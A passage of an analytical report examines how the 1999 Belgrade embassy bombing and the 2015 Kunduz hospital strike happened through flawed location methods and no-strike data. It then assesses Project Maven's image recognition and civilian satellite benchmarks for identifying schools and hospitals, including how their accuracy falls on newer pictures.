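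An intelligence officer therefore estimated where number 2 should be. On the 1997 map, the officer marked three buildings with known addresses, two hotels and a party headquarters, about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from those buildings to the boulevard and assumed that each line met the same house number at both ends. A line from a hotel at number 10 on its own street, for example, would mark number 10 on the boulevard. This method works only if parallel streets are numbered in the same sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. The streets in New Belgrade were not, and the estimate fell on the embassy, which stood on a side street.

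Soldiers learn this technique for finding distant points on the ground. It gives an approximate position, which may be good enough for a patrol but not for a 2,000-pound bomb. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had arrived at the location, and the package the agency sent out included no warning about the method. Hamre (1999), then deputy defence secretary, told the same House committee in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia* that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had named the method.

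Hamre also testified that this was the only misidentification during target development among some 900 targets, which he called a success rate of 99.9 per cent. The figure was provisional, because the Pentagon had not yet explained 14 of the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage. It may also be too favourable, because the same error might never have come to light if the bomb had hit an empty office instead of an embassy, whose government was certain to complain. Even at Hamre's rate, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about one such mistake.

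### Why the databases had the old address

Many Americans knew where the embassy was. US officials had visited the new building, the address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and a 1997 US intelligence report gave it correctly. But that report was about something else, and nobody copied the address into a database. Much the same happened to the 2019 remark about the Minab school.

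Tenet told the committee that the databases existed "to catalog targets not non-targets". Analysts put military sites first because those sites could threaten US forces, and gave embassies little attention because nobody planned to attack them. Maintaining the databases was unrewarding work, and managers often cut it first when money or staff ran short. Tenet thought the intelligence agencies had for too long moved people from basic upkeep to current operations, and he did not accept that the shortage of resources was the main cause.

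This way of setting priorities leaves protected sites with the most outdated entries, although an error in one of them can be as deadly as an error about a missile battery. Pilots also tend to discover errors about a battery, because they find it missing or it shoots at them, but nothing similar alerts them when an embassy moves across town.

Press reports at the time put much of the blame on the 1997 map, which showed the embassy in Old Belgrade and an unnamed building on its real site. In testimony, the CIA played down the map's role, arguing that any city map is out of date the day after publication and that accurate databases matter more. That argument is partly fair, but the databases were no better than the map.

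### A check that shared the error

Staff checked the proposed target for sensitive sites nearby. The embassy was at the aiming point, but the databases put it about four miles away. A search wide enough to find it would have taken in much of the city, and the check would have been useless.

Checking more than one database did not reveal the error. According to Pickering, the government had not built its target database and its "no-hit" list independently, so both contained the embassy's old address. At US European Command, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those in a database that the government mapping agency had filled in. The two sets matched because both came from the same mistaken estimate.

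Satellite images did not expose the mistake either, because they showed no flags, seals or other markings. Several intelligence agencies should also have evaluated the proposal before approval, but nobody outside the Defense Department examined it after European Command submitted it.

A correct embassy entry would have stopped this strike, as Tenet said, but it would not have fixed the method that chose the building. If the officer's lines had met at an apartment block that was on no list, the distance check would have passed it, however well analysts maintained the embassy records. The only person known to have challenged the location was an intelligence officer who came across the proposal by chance.

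### The officer who doubted the target

He remembered seeing information some years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and told him so. That evening he found information that tended to support his memory, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course on 6 and 7 May. He did not yet know that the directorate was on the target list.

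When the analyst returned on Friday afternoon, he learned that the strike was due that night. He could not reach his first contact, and by the time he spoke to another officer in Naples, the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate directorate target. The matter never reached a senior manager. The New York Times reported that an internal review by the CIA's inspector general found that the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded.

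His doubt that the building was the directorate should have been enough to hold the strike until somebody resolved it, even though he never suspected that the building was an embassy. The procedure gave him no way to suspend a target, so he had to telephone busy colleagues one at a time and persuade them about a matter outside his normal duties.

### China's rejection and the claims of a deliberate strike

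China called an emergency meeting of the Security Council within hours. The United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999) records China's statement that NATO, led by the United States, had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recounts that Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan met Pickering in Beijing in June. China rejected the conclusion that the bombing had been a mistake, and many of its officials continued to suspect that it was deliberate.

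In October 1999, the *Observer* in London and *Politiken* in Copenhagen cited unnamed NATO sources who said the alliance had bombed the building on purpose because the embassy was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army. The American and British governments denied it.

Pickering had already answered an earlier version of the theory, in which a few American officials had arranged the attack because they thought the embassy was helping Belgrade. He argued that the United States had no reason to do it, since it needed China's support at the Security Council to end the conflict. He also pointed out that the errors had arisen in three separate places, some as early as 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a plotter would only have needed to know about the old database errors and leave them uncorrected.

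The officer's telephone calls are better evidence. Staff in Naples thought he was discussing which directorate building they were about to hit, which suggests they believed the target was the directorate. This evidence also comes from the American government, but the whole account is detailed, embarrasses the CIA and can be partly checked against street maps. A mistake is still the more likely explanation, though anyone who distrusts the officials has reason to want evidence beyond their own review.

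### A correct entry for the hospital in Kunduz

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) opened a trauma centre in Kunduz in August 2011 and treated wounded people from both sides of the war there. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which US Central Command released with redactions, the centre had been on the no-strike list since 28 October 2014.

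The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. The next day MSF sent the NATO headquarters in Kabul the coordinates of its four sites in the city, and at least 35 people in the American and NATO commands received the trauma centre's position by email before the strike. The no-strike list was correct for the trauma centre, the hospital that the gunship hit, but it did not include the other three sites until 23 October.

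That crew, in an AC-130 gunship, was supporting American special forces who were holding a police compound in the city. Afghan troops planned to clear a building of the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service, which insurgents had seized. It stood about 400 metres from the hospital. The investigation recorded repeated chances to compare the hospital's position with the list or with the target:

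| When | Chance to use the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 and 30 September | Staff write and review two plans for operations in the city | The approval process does not require a no-strike check, and nobody makes one |
| 2 October, 6.47 p.m. | A headquarters emails the hospital's location to a member of the crew | The crew leaves 69 minutes early, an aircraft communications system fails, and nobody confirms receipt |
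| 3 October, from 1 a.m. | The crew watches the hospital for 68 minutes | It does not compare the position with the list or report it to the ground force |
| 2.07 a.m. | The crew radios the target's coordinates to headquarters | Nobody acknowledges or plots them |
| 2.08 a.m. | None | The gunship opens fire |
| 2.19 a.m. | MSF phones a US officer to report the attack | Headquarters questions the crew but does not order a ceasefire |
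| 2.33 a.m. | The same officer returns, and the coordinates match the hospital on the headquarters display | Firing stops at about 2.38 a.m. |

The gunship carried no printed charts of protected sites and no digital copy of the no-strike list. After the communications failure, headquarters could still have sent the information by radio, and the crew could have asked for it. The investigators concluded that the crew should have known the hospital was on the list and should have asked.

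### A description that fitted the wrong compound

The ground force gave the crew the coordinates of the intelligence building. A threat from the ground had driven the aircraft into a wider orbit, which made its sensors less accurate, and the camera settled on an empty field. The crew searched nearby for something that looked like a target and found a large walled compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked the controller, the soldier directing air support, whether this was the objective, and fifteen seconds later the controller said it was.

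Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see either building. They relied on descriptions from Afghan partners, some of which came through an interpreter. The crew did not know this, and the controller's wording suggested that he could see what the aircraft's camera showed. When the navigator reported nine people in the compound, the controller replied at once that the Taliban held it and that the nine were hostile.

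The aircraft then moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. A crew member entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the intelligence building, which he thought looked like a prison. He asked for confirmation before the crew declared anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged him but told the controller only that the coordinates led to an open field. The ground force never learned that the coordinates now led to another compound.

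Instead the crew asked for a description. The controller described an outer wall with several buildings inside and an arched gate, which he later placed on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate to the north, while the intelligence building had only a southern vehicle gate. One crew member later wrote that the match had given them "100% certainty". Walls and multiple buildings are common in Afghan cities, and the one distinctive feature, the gate, matched the hospital. When the description and the coordinates disagreed, the crew trusted the description.

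The commander authorised fire because he believed the Afghan convoy had come under attack near its objective, but the convoy was still about nine kilometres away. The gunship fired 211 rounds over half an hour. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, but MSF (2016) later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

### MSF's account and the American findings

MSF's own review, in November 2015, drew on staff interviews, phone records, emails and photographs, including satellite images. In its letter on the findings, reproduced in Progress Pond's *MSF Releases Internal Review of Kunduz Hospital Attack*, MSF stated that there had been no armed combatants in the compound and no fighting in the immediate area. US investigators broadly agreed about weapons, finding that the hospital had enforced its ban on them with rare exceptions. About half the hospital's patients on 30 September were Taliban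 fighters, but a hospital does not lose its protection by treating wounded fighters.

The US and MSF disagree about how long the attack lasted and why it happened. The US timeline gives half an hour, while MSF maintained that it lasted more than an hour (KPBS, 2016). MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", but he acknowledged that the charity did not have the view from the cockpit or know what had happened in the chain of command. The cockpit recordings help to explain the second disagreement, because the crew did mean to destroy the building and kill the people in it, whom they had taken for Taliban.

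MSF (2015) wanted the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body outside the American and Afghan governments, to investigate. Its president wrote that neither government had yet agreed. Centcom (2016) announced that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, a label it described as typically reserved for intentional acts. That answer is incomplete, because under the Galić judgment recklessness can be enough for a war crime. A court would examine the crew member's unanswered request for confirmation and the decision to fire on people whom nobody had seen do anything hostile.

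### What changed after each strike

The Belgrade reforms dealt mainly with the data. The government promised to report every new or relocated foreign embassy to the people who maintained the databases, and to ask other governments where their buildings were. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up faster procedures for critical updates. Hamre also suggested stating in each target folder how staff had found the location, with a higher standard for city office buildings than for large, distinctive sites such as refineries. This step would have addressed the original error, and reviewers could have applied it to any building. The reporting duty that Tenet and Pickering described covered embassies but not schools or clinics.

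After Kunduz, the main task was to get the existing no-strike list to the people who needed it. Commanders added the list to the approval process for operations, gave more than 9,000 people extra training and required that the list be loaded into aircraft systems before take-off. They also checked the coordinates of medical sites and gave MSF a direct line to the US command centre. Sixteen service members faced possible administrative or disciplinary action. The measures taken included suspensions and reprimands, but no criminal charges.

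If the list is loaded in advance, the crew doesn't depend on a radio link but must still compare the target with the list. The stored copy can also become outdated during the flight. If MSF opened an emergency clinic in the afternoon, the clinic would be missing from a list that a gunship had loaded at noon. It would also be missing from the central database until somebody entered it.

### Which error could a classifier have caught?

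In Belgrade, image recognition would probably have caught neither the wrong location nor the wrong embassy record. A perfect image classifier would have labelled the building an office, which is what the planners expected the directorate to occupy. Hamre made the same point about human analysts when he contrasted office buildings with railway yards and refineries, which can be recognised by their shape. Software could have found the embassy by searching phone books and diplomatic lists for the address, but that does not depend on recognising images.

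Kunduz is a better case for an onboard classifier than Belgrade. The crew watched a working hospital for more than an hour without recognising it, and at least one of them had observed the same compound on an earlier mission. An onboard warning of a possible medical site might have made them stop and ask, even with communications down. The classifier would have had to work on night-time video from a moving aircraft, so good results on daytime satellite photographs would be weak evidence that it could. A stored copy of the no-strike list and an automatic distance check would have been simpler and more reliable, because the hospital was already on the list.

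Some kinds of image recognition would have made the crew more confident in their mistake. Software that compared the two compounds with the controller's description would probably also have picked the hospital, because only the hospital had a gate on the north side.

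## Project Maven's image recognition, from 2017 to 2026

The US military has used image recognition in the field since December 2017, when Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, sent models to Somalia, Iraq and Syria. "Maven" now refers to both the programme, which trains computer-vision models to find objects in pictures and video, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that displays the models' output alongside other data. The Minab record passed through this software, but there is no public account of the vision models processing images of the school.

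Much of what the public knows about these models comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a feature on Maven in 2024 and a book about it in 2026. Reviewers and other journalists repeat her figures, so two articles that agree on a number may both have taken it from her.

### What the models look for

By 2017 American drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes five people staring at one drone feed all day and still missing a lot. The Pentagon approved Project Maven that April after seeing a demonstration model, for which a start-up had charged $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

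Later models did similar work. They detected people and vehicles in Somalia and were used to search for tanks in Ukraine, and engineers later adapted some to recognise Chinese destroyers. The encyclopedia entry *Project Maven* describes the training data as labelled sets of "military assets and infrastructure". Infrastructure may include some buildings, such as hangars or radar stations, but the entry mentions no category for schools or hospitals.

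A detector can report only the categories its developers trained it to detect. A model trained on tanks, trucks and artillery treats everything else as background, including schools, fields and car parks. The absence of a box around a school means only that the model detected no tanks, trucks or artillery there, and is not evidence of whether the building is civilian or military.

A correct detection may not show whether the people present are civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the men inside as three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's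 claim of harm. If his account is right, the model still made no detection error, because the vehicle it detected was there.

One of Maven's original purposes was to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). But a model can detect every vehicle around a building correctly without establishing what the building is used for. Vehicles that arrive at a walled compound every morning could belong to a garrison or to parents dropping off children at a school.

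### From a labelled picture to an accepted detection

To build a detector, developers collect images like those they expect it to process. People draw a box around each object of interest and label it. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. During training, the software compares the model's boxes with the human ones and adjusts the model to reduce the differences. Developers should then test the model on labelled images not used in training.

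A typical detector outputs many boxes for each new image, each with a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operators set a threshold, and the software hides boxes that score below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a user would see a truck that scored 0.52 but not one that scored 0.48. Lowering the threshold reveals more real trucks and more sheds mislabelled as trucks.

A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the label is right only if the developers have checked the scores against known answers on similar images. Even then, it does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the object is hostile. CSIS's account of Maven does not mention scores or thresholds.

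The user then accepts or rejects the label. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of Manson's Bloomberg feature, which describes an exercise in North Carolina in 2020. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images while an AI program scanned them too. The program proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, the soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers could judge from a picture whether the object was a tank, but a picture may not show whether a building is still a barracks.

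### The published accuracy figures

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven date from the 2024 reporting. In tests of recognising military objects such as tanks, Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's performance fell in snow. The models tested are now more than two years old.

Manson's book gives other figures, mostly for still earlier models. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It summarises an article in The Intercept that draws on the book.

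| Models and setting | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Detection accuracy below 30 per cent, at times below 10 | Bot Mutiny |
| Early operational use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | Success rate of 70 per cent, then 30 | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60 per cent, against 84 for human analysts | Bloomberg |

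These results measure different things and cannot be compared directly. Kraus's figure is the share of the model's boxes that were false. The 60 per cent appears to be the share of objects that Maven identified correctly. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks, and a model draws 200 boxes, 90 of them around different tanks. The model has found 90 per cent of the tanks, but 55 per cent of its boxes are wrong.

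The share of objects found also depends on how analysts and software divide the work. If Maven finds 60 per cent of objects and analysts look only at its boxes, they can find at most 60 per cent. If the analysts also recognise only 84 per cent of the correct boxes, the share falls to about 50 per cent. If they search every image themselves as well, the combined share could reach about 94 per cent, because an object is missed only if both Maven and the analysts miss it (0.40 × 0.16 = 0.064). Both calculations assume that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, since a tank under a camouflage net is hard for both people and software to spot.

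Newer accuracy figures are scarce. CSIS says the Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no error rate. The recent figures measure volume. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before engineers added language models and 5,000 afterwards, or about one every 17 seconds.

None of these figures measures how well a model recognises schools or hospitals. The results for tanks can't be used to estimate this, because a detector could find every tank and still have no means of flagging a school. The 84 per cent figure for humans doesn't apply to these buildings either, because analysts who can recognise a tank may know little about what a converted school looks like from above.

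Military planners accept different amounts of error in different places. Manson told Bateman that, in a war with China, the US might use models that could detect a ship but not identify it. The argument is that civilian vessels would have had time to leave that part of the sea, an assumption nobody can make about a town with a school in it.

### Snow, jungle and overnight retraining

The fall from 70 to 30 per cent between Afghanistan and the Philippines is a clear case of distribution shift. The models had learned to pick out people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines the background was dense green jungle. Snow in Ukraine made tanks harder to recognise in a similar way, because it changed the background and could cover part of the vehicle. As with the canopied schoolyards described earlier, more labelled pictures could help the model recover.

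The 18th Airborne Corps tried this in early 2022, when it sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By Manson's account, the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The cell gathered more satellite images and pressed companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms, which the team retrained overnight on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

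That column was unusually good training material because it supplied many examples in one place, and nobody doubted what the vehicles were, so people could label them quickly. However, *Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Developers who label pictures of such wrecks must first decide what they want the model to find, because a wreck may still have the shape of a tank but is no longer worth attacking.

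Public accounts of the retraining don't include accuracy figures from before and after it or describe how the team tested each new version. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in a day. This is evidence that the system had become useful to its operators, but it doesn't show how many detections were wrong. An overnight schedule also leaves little time to test a model on images from other regions or seasons, so a version retrained on images of one column in the snow might perform well the next morning but worse after the snow melts.

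The method would work poorly for schools. Reliable labels would be much harder to collect overnight because schools are not grouped along a road where their identity is obvious.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In Somalia, Maven's first models went to Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, so the training data at least covered the right terrain. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

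On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published their analysis of what followed. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) and Shabibi's version for Airwars use Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

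| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Recorded deaths more than tripled, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. If the earlier rate had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher rate. A single bad strike in the earlier period could have erased the difference in rates, since eight more deaths among the first 64 strikes would have made them equal.

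A change in the rules could also have produced more strikes, and more dangerous ones, without any software. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. According to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023), a US task force operating under loosened rules mistook a woman and a child for an adult man and killed both.

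The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. It would be better to compare those nine months with the period after December 2017, since the looser rules applied to both. This would still be a weak test, because nine months contain few strikes and the fighting changed from year to year.

December 2017 is also a doubtful starting date for Maven's influence. Kraus recounts that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes be useful for detecting people and vehicles. So Maven was at the base but had no effect for an unknown part of the "after" period.

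The death counts are minimums based on local reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the source of the records may have changed partway through the second period. Official figures are not a useful check on these counts. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade.

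Airwars found no sign that harm had fallen, which counts against the claim that AI made American strikes safer. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. One member of the Maven team has argued that using it on drone feeds earlier would have saved the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021. His evidence is no better than that of critics who blame Maven for harm in Somalia. Maven may also have made individual strikes more accurate while still increasing the number of deaths, by finding more targets to strike.

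To separate these possibilities, investigators would need to know, for each strike, whether a Maven detection was on the screen, whether anyone accepted it and what other intelligence supported the decision. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, and the military may not know the answer for individual strikes. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes a US official as saying the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about one of the deadly strikes from that campaign, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI.

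## Civilian experiments: recognising a building's use from satellite images

Public accounts of Maven do not show how often its models recognise a school or a hospital. Civilian researchers have measured this for their own models, using commercial satellite images. Their results are the nearest substitute that outsiders can check, but they do not give the error rate of any military system, which may have sharper images and other information.

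Some researchers sort buildings and land in satellite images into dozens of uses, and their data show how models perform on images newer than those used in training. UNICEF and its partners check only whether an image contains a school, because they want to find schools that still need an internet connection.

### Sorting sites into 62 uses

The main open data set, described in *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017), contains more than a million satellite images from 207 countries and territories. Johns Hopkins University and the satellite company DigitalGlobe produced it with support from the US intelligence community's research agency. Each image has at least one box marking a site, with a label for the site's use. The 62 uses include hospital, military facility and educational institution, but there is no narrower label for schools. A 63rd label covers boxes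 that contain none of the 62.

The team took candidate sites from maps made by volunteers, such as OpenStreetMap, but checked the labels because many were missing, wrong or inconsistent. OpenStreetMap may also give only a site's present use, which may not match older pictures of it. The first and last pictures of a site were taken on average 3.8 years apart. Online workers looked at a satellite picture of each site and confirmed or rejected the label. A smaller, more trusted group then drew boxes around the sites, and another group graded the boxes. Altogether 642 people spent about 2,800 hours on the work.

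The researchers then trained several models and tested them on sites not used in training. They gave one model only metadata without any images. The metadata included the location, date, camera angle and size of the box.

| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Image sequence and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Educational institution | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Military facility | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
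| Office building | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Wind farm | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R). For hospitals, precision is the share of sites labelled "hospital" that are hospitals, and recall is the share of hospitals that the model finds. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high. With images alone, the average over all 62 categories was 0.68. Hospitals and educational institutions scored well below that, and office buildings scored lowest of all. The result for office buildings fits Hamre's remark after the Belgrade bombing that offices are hard to recognise by their shape.

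Each miss lowers recall, but recall cannot be calculated from F1 alone. A score of 0.46 is compatible with any recall from about 30 per cent (if every site labelled "hospital" is one) to 100 per cent (if most of them are not). Christie and colleagues published no table of which categories the model confused with which, so it is not known whether the model labelled the missed schools as offices or as military facilities. Those two errors would have very different consequences for targeting.

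The metadata column shows that a model given only metadata, with no images, could still identify many military facilities, perhaps because bases fill large boxes and cluster in certain countries. A model that learns that a large walled area in a certain region is usually a base may also label a school compound of that size as a base. Christie and colleagues checked whether metadata helped beyond such shortcuts by removing every test site that the metadata-only model had classified correctly. On the remaining sites, metadata still raised the average score slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70.

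Another difficulty is deciding where to draw the box around a site. In these experiments a person had already done this, and the model only identified what was inside. The researchers give the example of a Japanese educational institution where it is hard to tell which buildings belong together. In Minab, a box around the whole former compound would have included naval buildings as well as the school, and someone would have had to notice that the school was a separate site to draw a box around it alone. The researchers also gave the model a margin of surrounding ground as context, and more of it for small sites. Next to a base, that margin would contain military buildings.

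#### Several pictures of one place

Most sites in the data set have more than one picture. The simplest way to use them is to score each picture separately, add up the scores and choose the label with the highest total. With images only, this raised the average F1 score from 0.62 to 0.68, because a cloud or a bad angle in one picture matters less when there are others.

The method adds up the scores, which assumes that the site's use stays the same. In an invented example, a model has eight pictures of a building, five from its years as a barracks and three from after a school moved in. It gives each older picture 0.7 for "military facility" and 0.3 for "educational institution", and each newer one 0.2 and 0.8. The totals are 4.1 for the military label and 3.9 for the school, so the model labels the building military even though it recognised the school in every recent picture.

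A network that reads the images in order can learn to give later ones more weight. For "debris or rubble", a category defined by change, such a network raised the score from 0.40 to 0.61. For educational institutions, the score fell slightly. This may be because few of the schools in the data had recently been used for anything else, which would have given the network little change to learn from.

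### Old training pictures, new test pictures

In *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues (2020) rearranged the same collection to test how well a model labels pictures newer than those it was trained on. They trained a standard image network on 76,863 pictures taken from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on 11,327 other pictures from those years and 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. None of the test sites had appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of pictures the network labelled correctly.

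| Region | Same period as training | Later period | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| All pictures | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

Accuracy fell further as the gap in years between the pictures and the training data grew. On pictures from 2017, the last year in the test, it was 48.1 per cent.

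The model's accuracy fell severely on later pictures from Africa, a drop that the average obscures. Neither region nor time alone explains it, because African pictures from the training years were among the easiest to label, and accuracy on later pictures from the other four regions fell far less.

To find out how much of the loss came from old training data, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of pictures, half of them from 2013 to 2018. Its accuracy on the later pictures was 57.4 per cent, compared with 53.0 for the model trained only on old ones. Newer training pictures therefore recovered 4.4 of the 6.7 points lost, or about two thirds. In the worst region, accuracy rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent, which was still almost nine points below the average.

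It is less clear why accuracy fell so much in Africa. A shortage of training images cannot be the whole reason, because Oceania had even fewer and did better. Koh and colleagues suspect that construction in Africa looked more distinctive and changed faster over the period. They also note that the African images contain more single houses and fewer recreational facilities than those from elsewhere, which may account for part of the drop. They considered whether a new satellite introduced in 2014 was a cause, but found a gradual decline with no sudden break. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how same-period accuracy relates to accuracy on shifted data, also found that accuracy was generally lowest in Africa.

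Results for a whole continent are a poor guide to individual countries. The small loss for "Asia" is weak evidence about Iran, which supplied 540 of the original collection's sites, and weaker evidence about Afghanistan, which supplied 35. France supplied 7,470. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares countries instead and uses only pictures from 2016 and 2017 to minimise the effect of time. But it covers only the 25 countries or regions with the most training pictures, and the places where outsiders are likely to be choosing targets from the air often have the fewest.

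#### Thirteen ways to train

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a later cut-off, training models on pictures taken up to 2015 and testing them on pictures from 2016 and 2017. Accuracy fell from 58.1 per cent on same-period pictures to 54.1 per cent on later ones, and to 46.0 per cent in the worst year. The average loss was smaller than in the earlier test, as expected with more recent training data, although the two teams used different networks.

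The researchers compared 13 training methods, many of them designed to handle changing data. None did noticeably better on the later pictures than ordinary training on all the old pictures at once, and some did much worse. A model updated year by year, and trained only on each new batch, reached 44.3 per cent, ten points below the ordinary method. This kind of training pulls a model towards the latest batches, and the model can lose what it learned from earlier ones.

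That result matters for any military that updates its models in a hurry, as the 18th Airborne Corps did for Ukraine. Retraining on the old and new images together will probably produce a better model than training only on the latest ones, but it will take more computing time.

Both benchmarks use data sets chosen because performance fell noticeably over time, and WILDS left out several that showed only small losses. The figures therefore show that ageing can be a real problem for land-use models, but they do not measure how fast image models age in general.

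### How much of the gap remains in 2026

Newer methods have not closed the gap between results on same-period and later pictures. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), which reweights the training data according to the pictures' visual style, reports 50.2 per cent on later pictures, compared with 47.9 for a competing method. Its result was still 8.9 points lower than on same-period pictures. Ordinary training had already reached 53.0 per cent in 2020 with a different network, so a new method can outperform the others in a paper without being better than the classifiers users already have.

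Researchers have also tried larger models first trained on ordinary photographs, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) both report low accuracy when CLIP labels satellite images without further training. Training it on labelled satellite images helps a great deal, but further improvements are modest. Compared with its predecessor, the 2025 method added 3.1 points of worst-case accuracy to a smaller version of CLIP and 0.3 to a larger one. In the original WILDS test, accuracy in the worst region was 26 points lower on later images than on images from the same period as the training data.

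A "foundation model" is a large network that developers first train on huge numbers of unlabelled images, then adapt to a particular task with far fewer labelled ones. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compared several on recognising types of critical infrastructure in satellite images. DINOv3, a general-purpose model first trained on ordinary photographs, did best, ahead of the models built specially for satellite images. Its F1 score was 0.63 when common categories counted for more, but 0.58 when every category counted equally, because it did worse on rare ones. Fully adapting a model to the task improved every model the researchers tried this on, and most foundation models outperformed a small network trained from scratch only after that step.

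The score of 0.58 on infrastructure suggests that models released years after the WILDS test still have difficulty identifying a site's function from above. The score alone doesn't show how a model's accuracy changes on newer pictures, and the categories differ from those in the older data set. The leading commercial systems of 2026 are much larger than any of the models in these studies and might do better on the same pictures. Until someone publishes a test of those systems, the safest assumption is that accuracy still falls on newer pictures by about as much as it did in 2020.

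Ageing is a smaller problem than the WILDS model's basic inaccuracy. The model gave the wrong label about 40 per cent of the time even on pictures from its own training years. A military that retrained such a model every month would still have a poor guide to how a building is used.

### Looking only for schools

Models do much better when they have to answer a single question. Giga, a joint initiative of UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union, aims to connect every school to the internet by 2030, so it needs to know where they are. In *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024) trained models to find primary and secondary schools in ten African countries.

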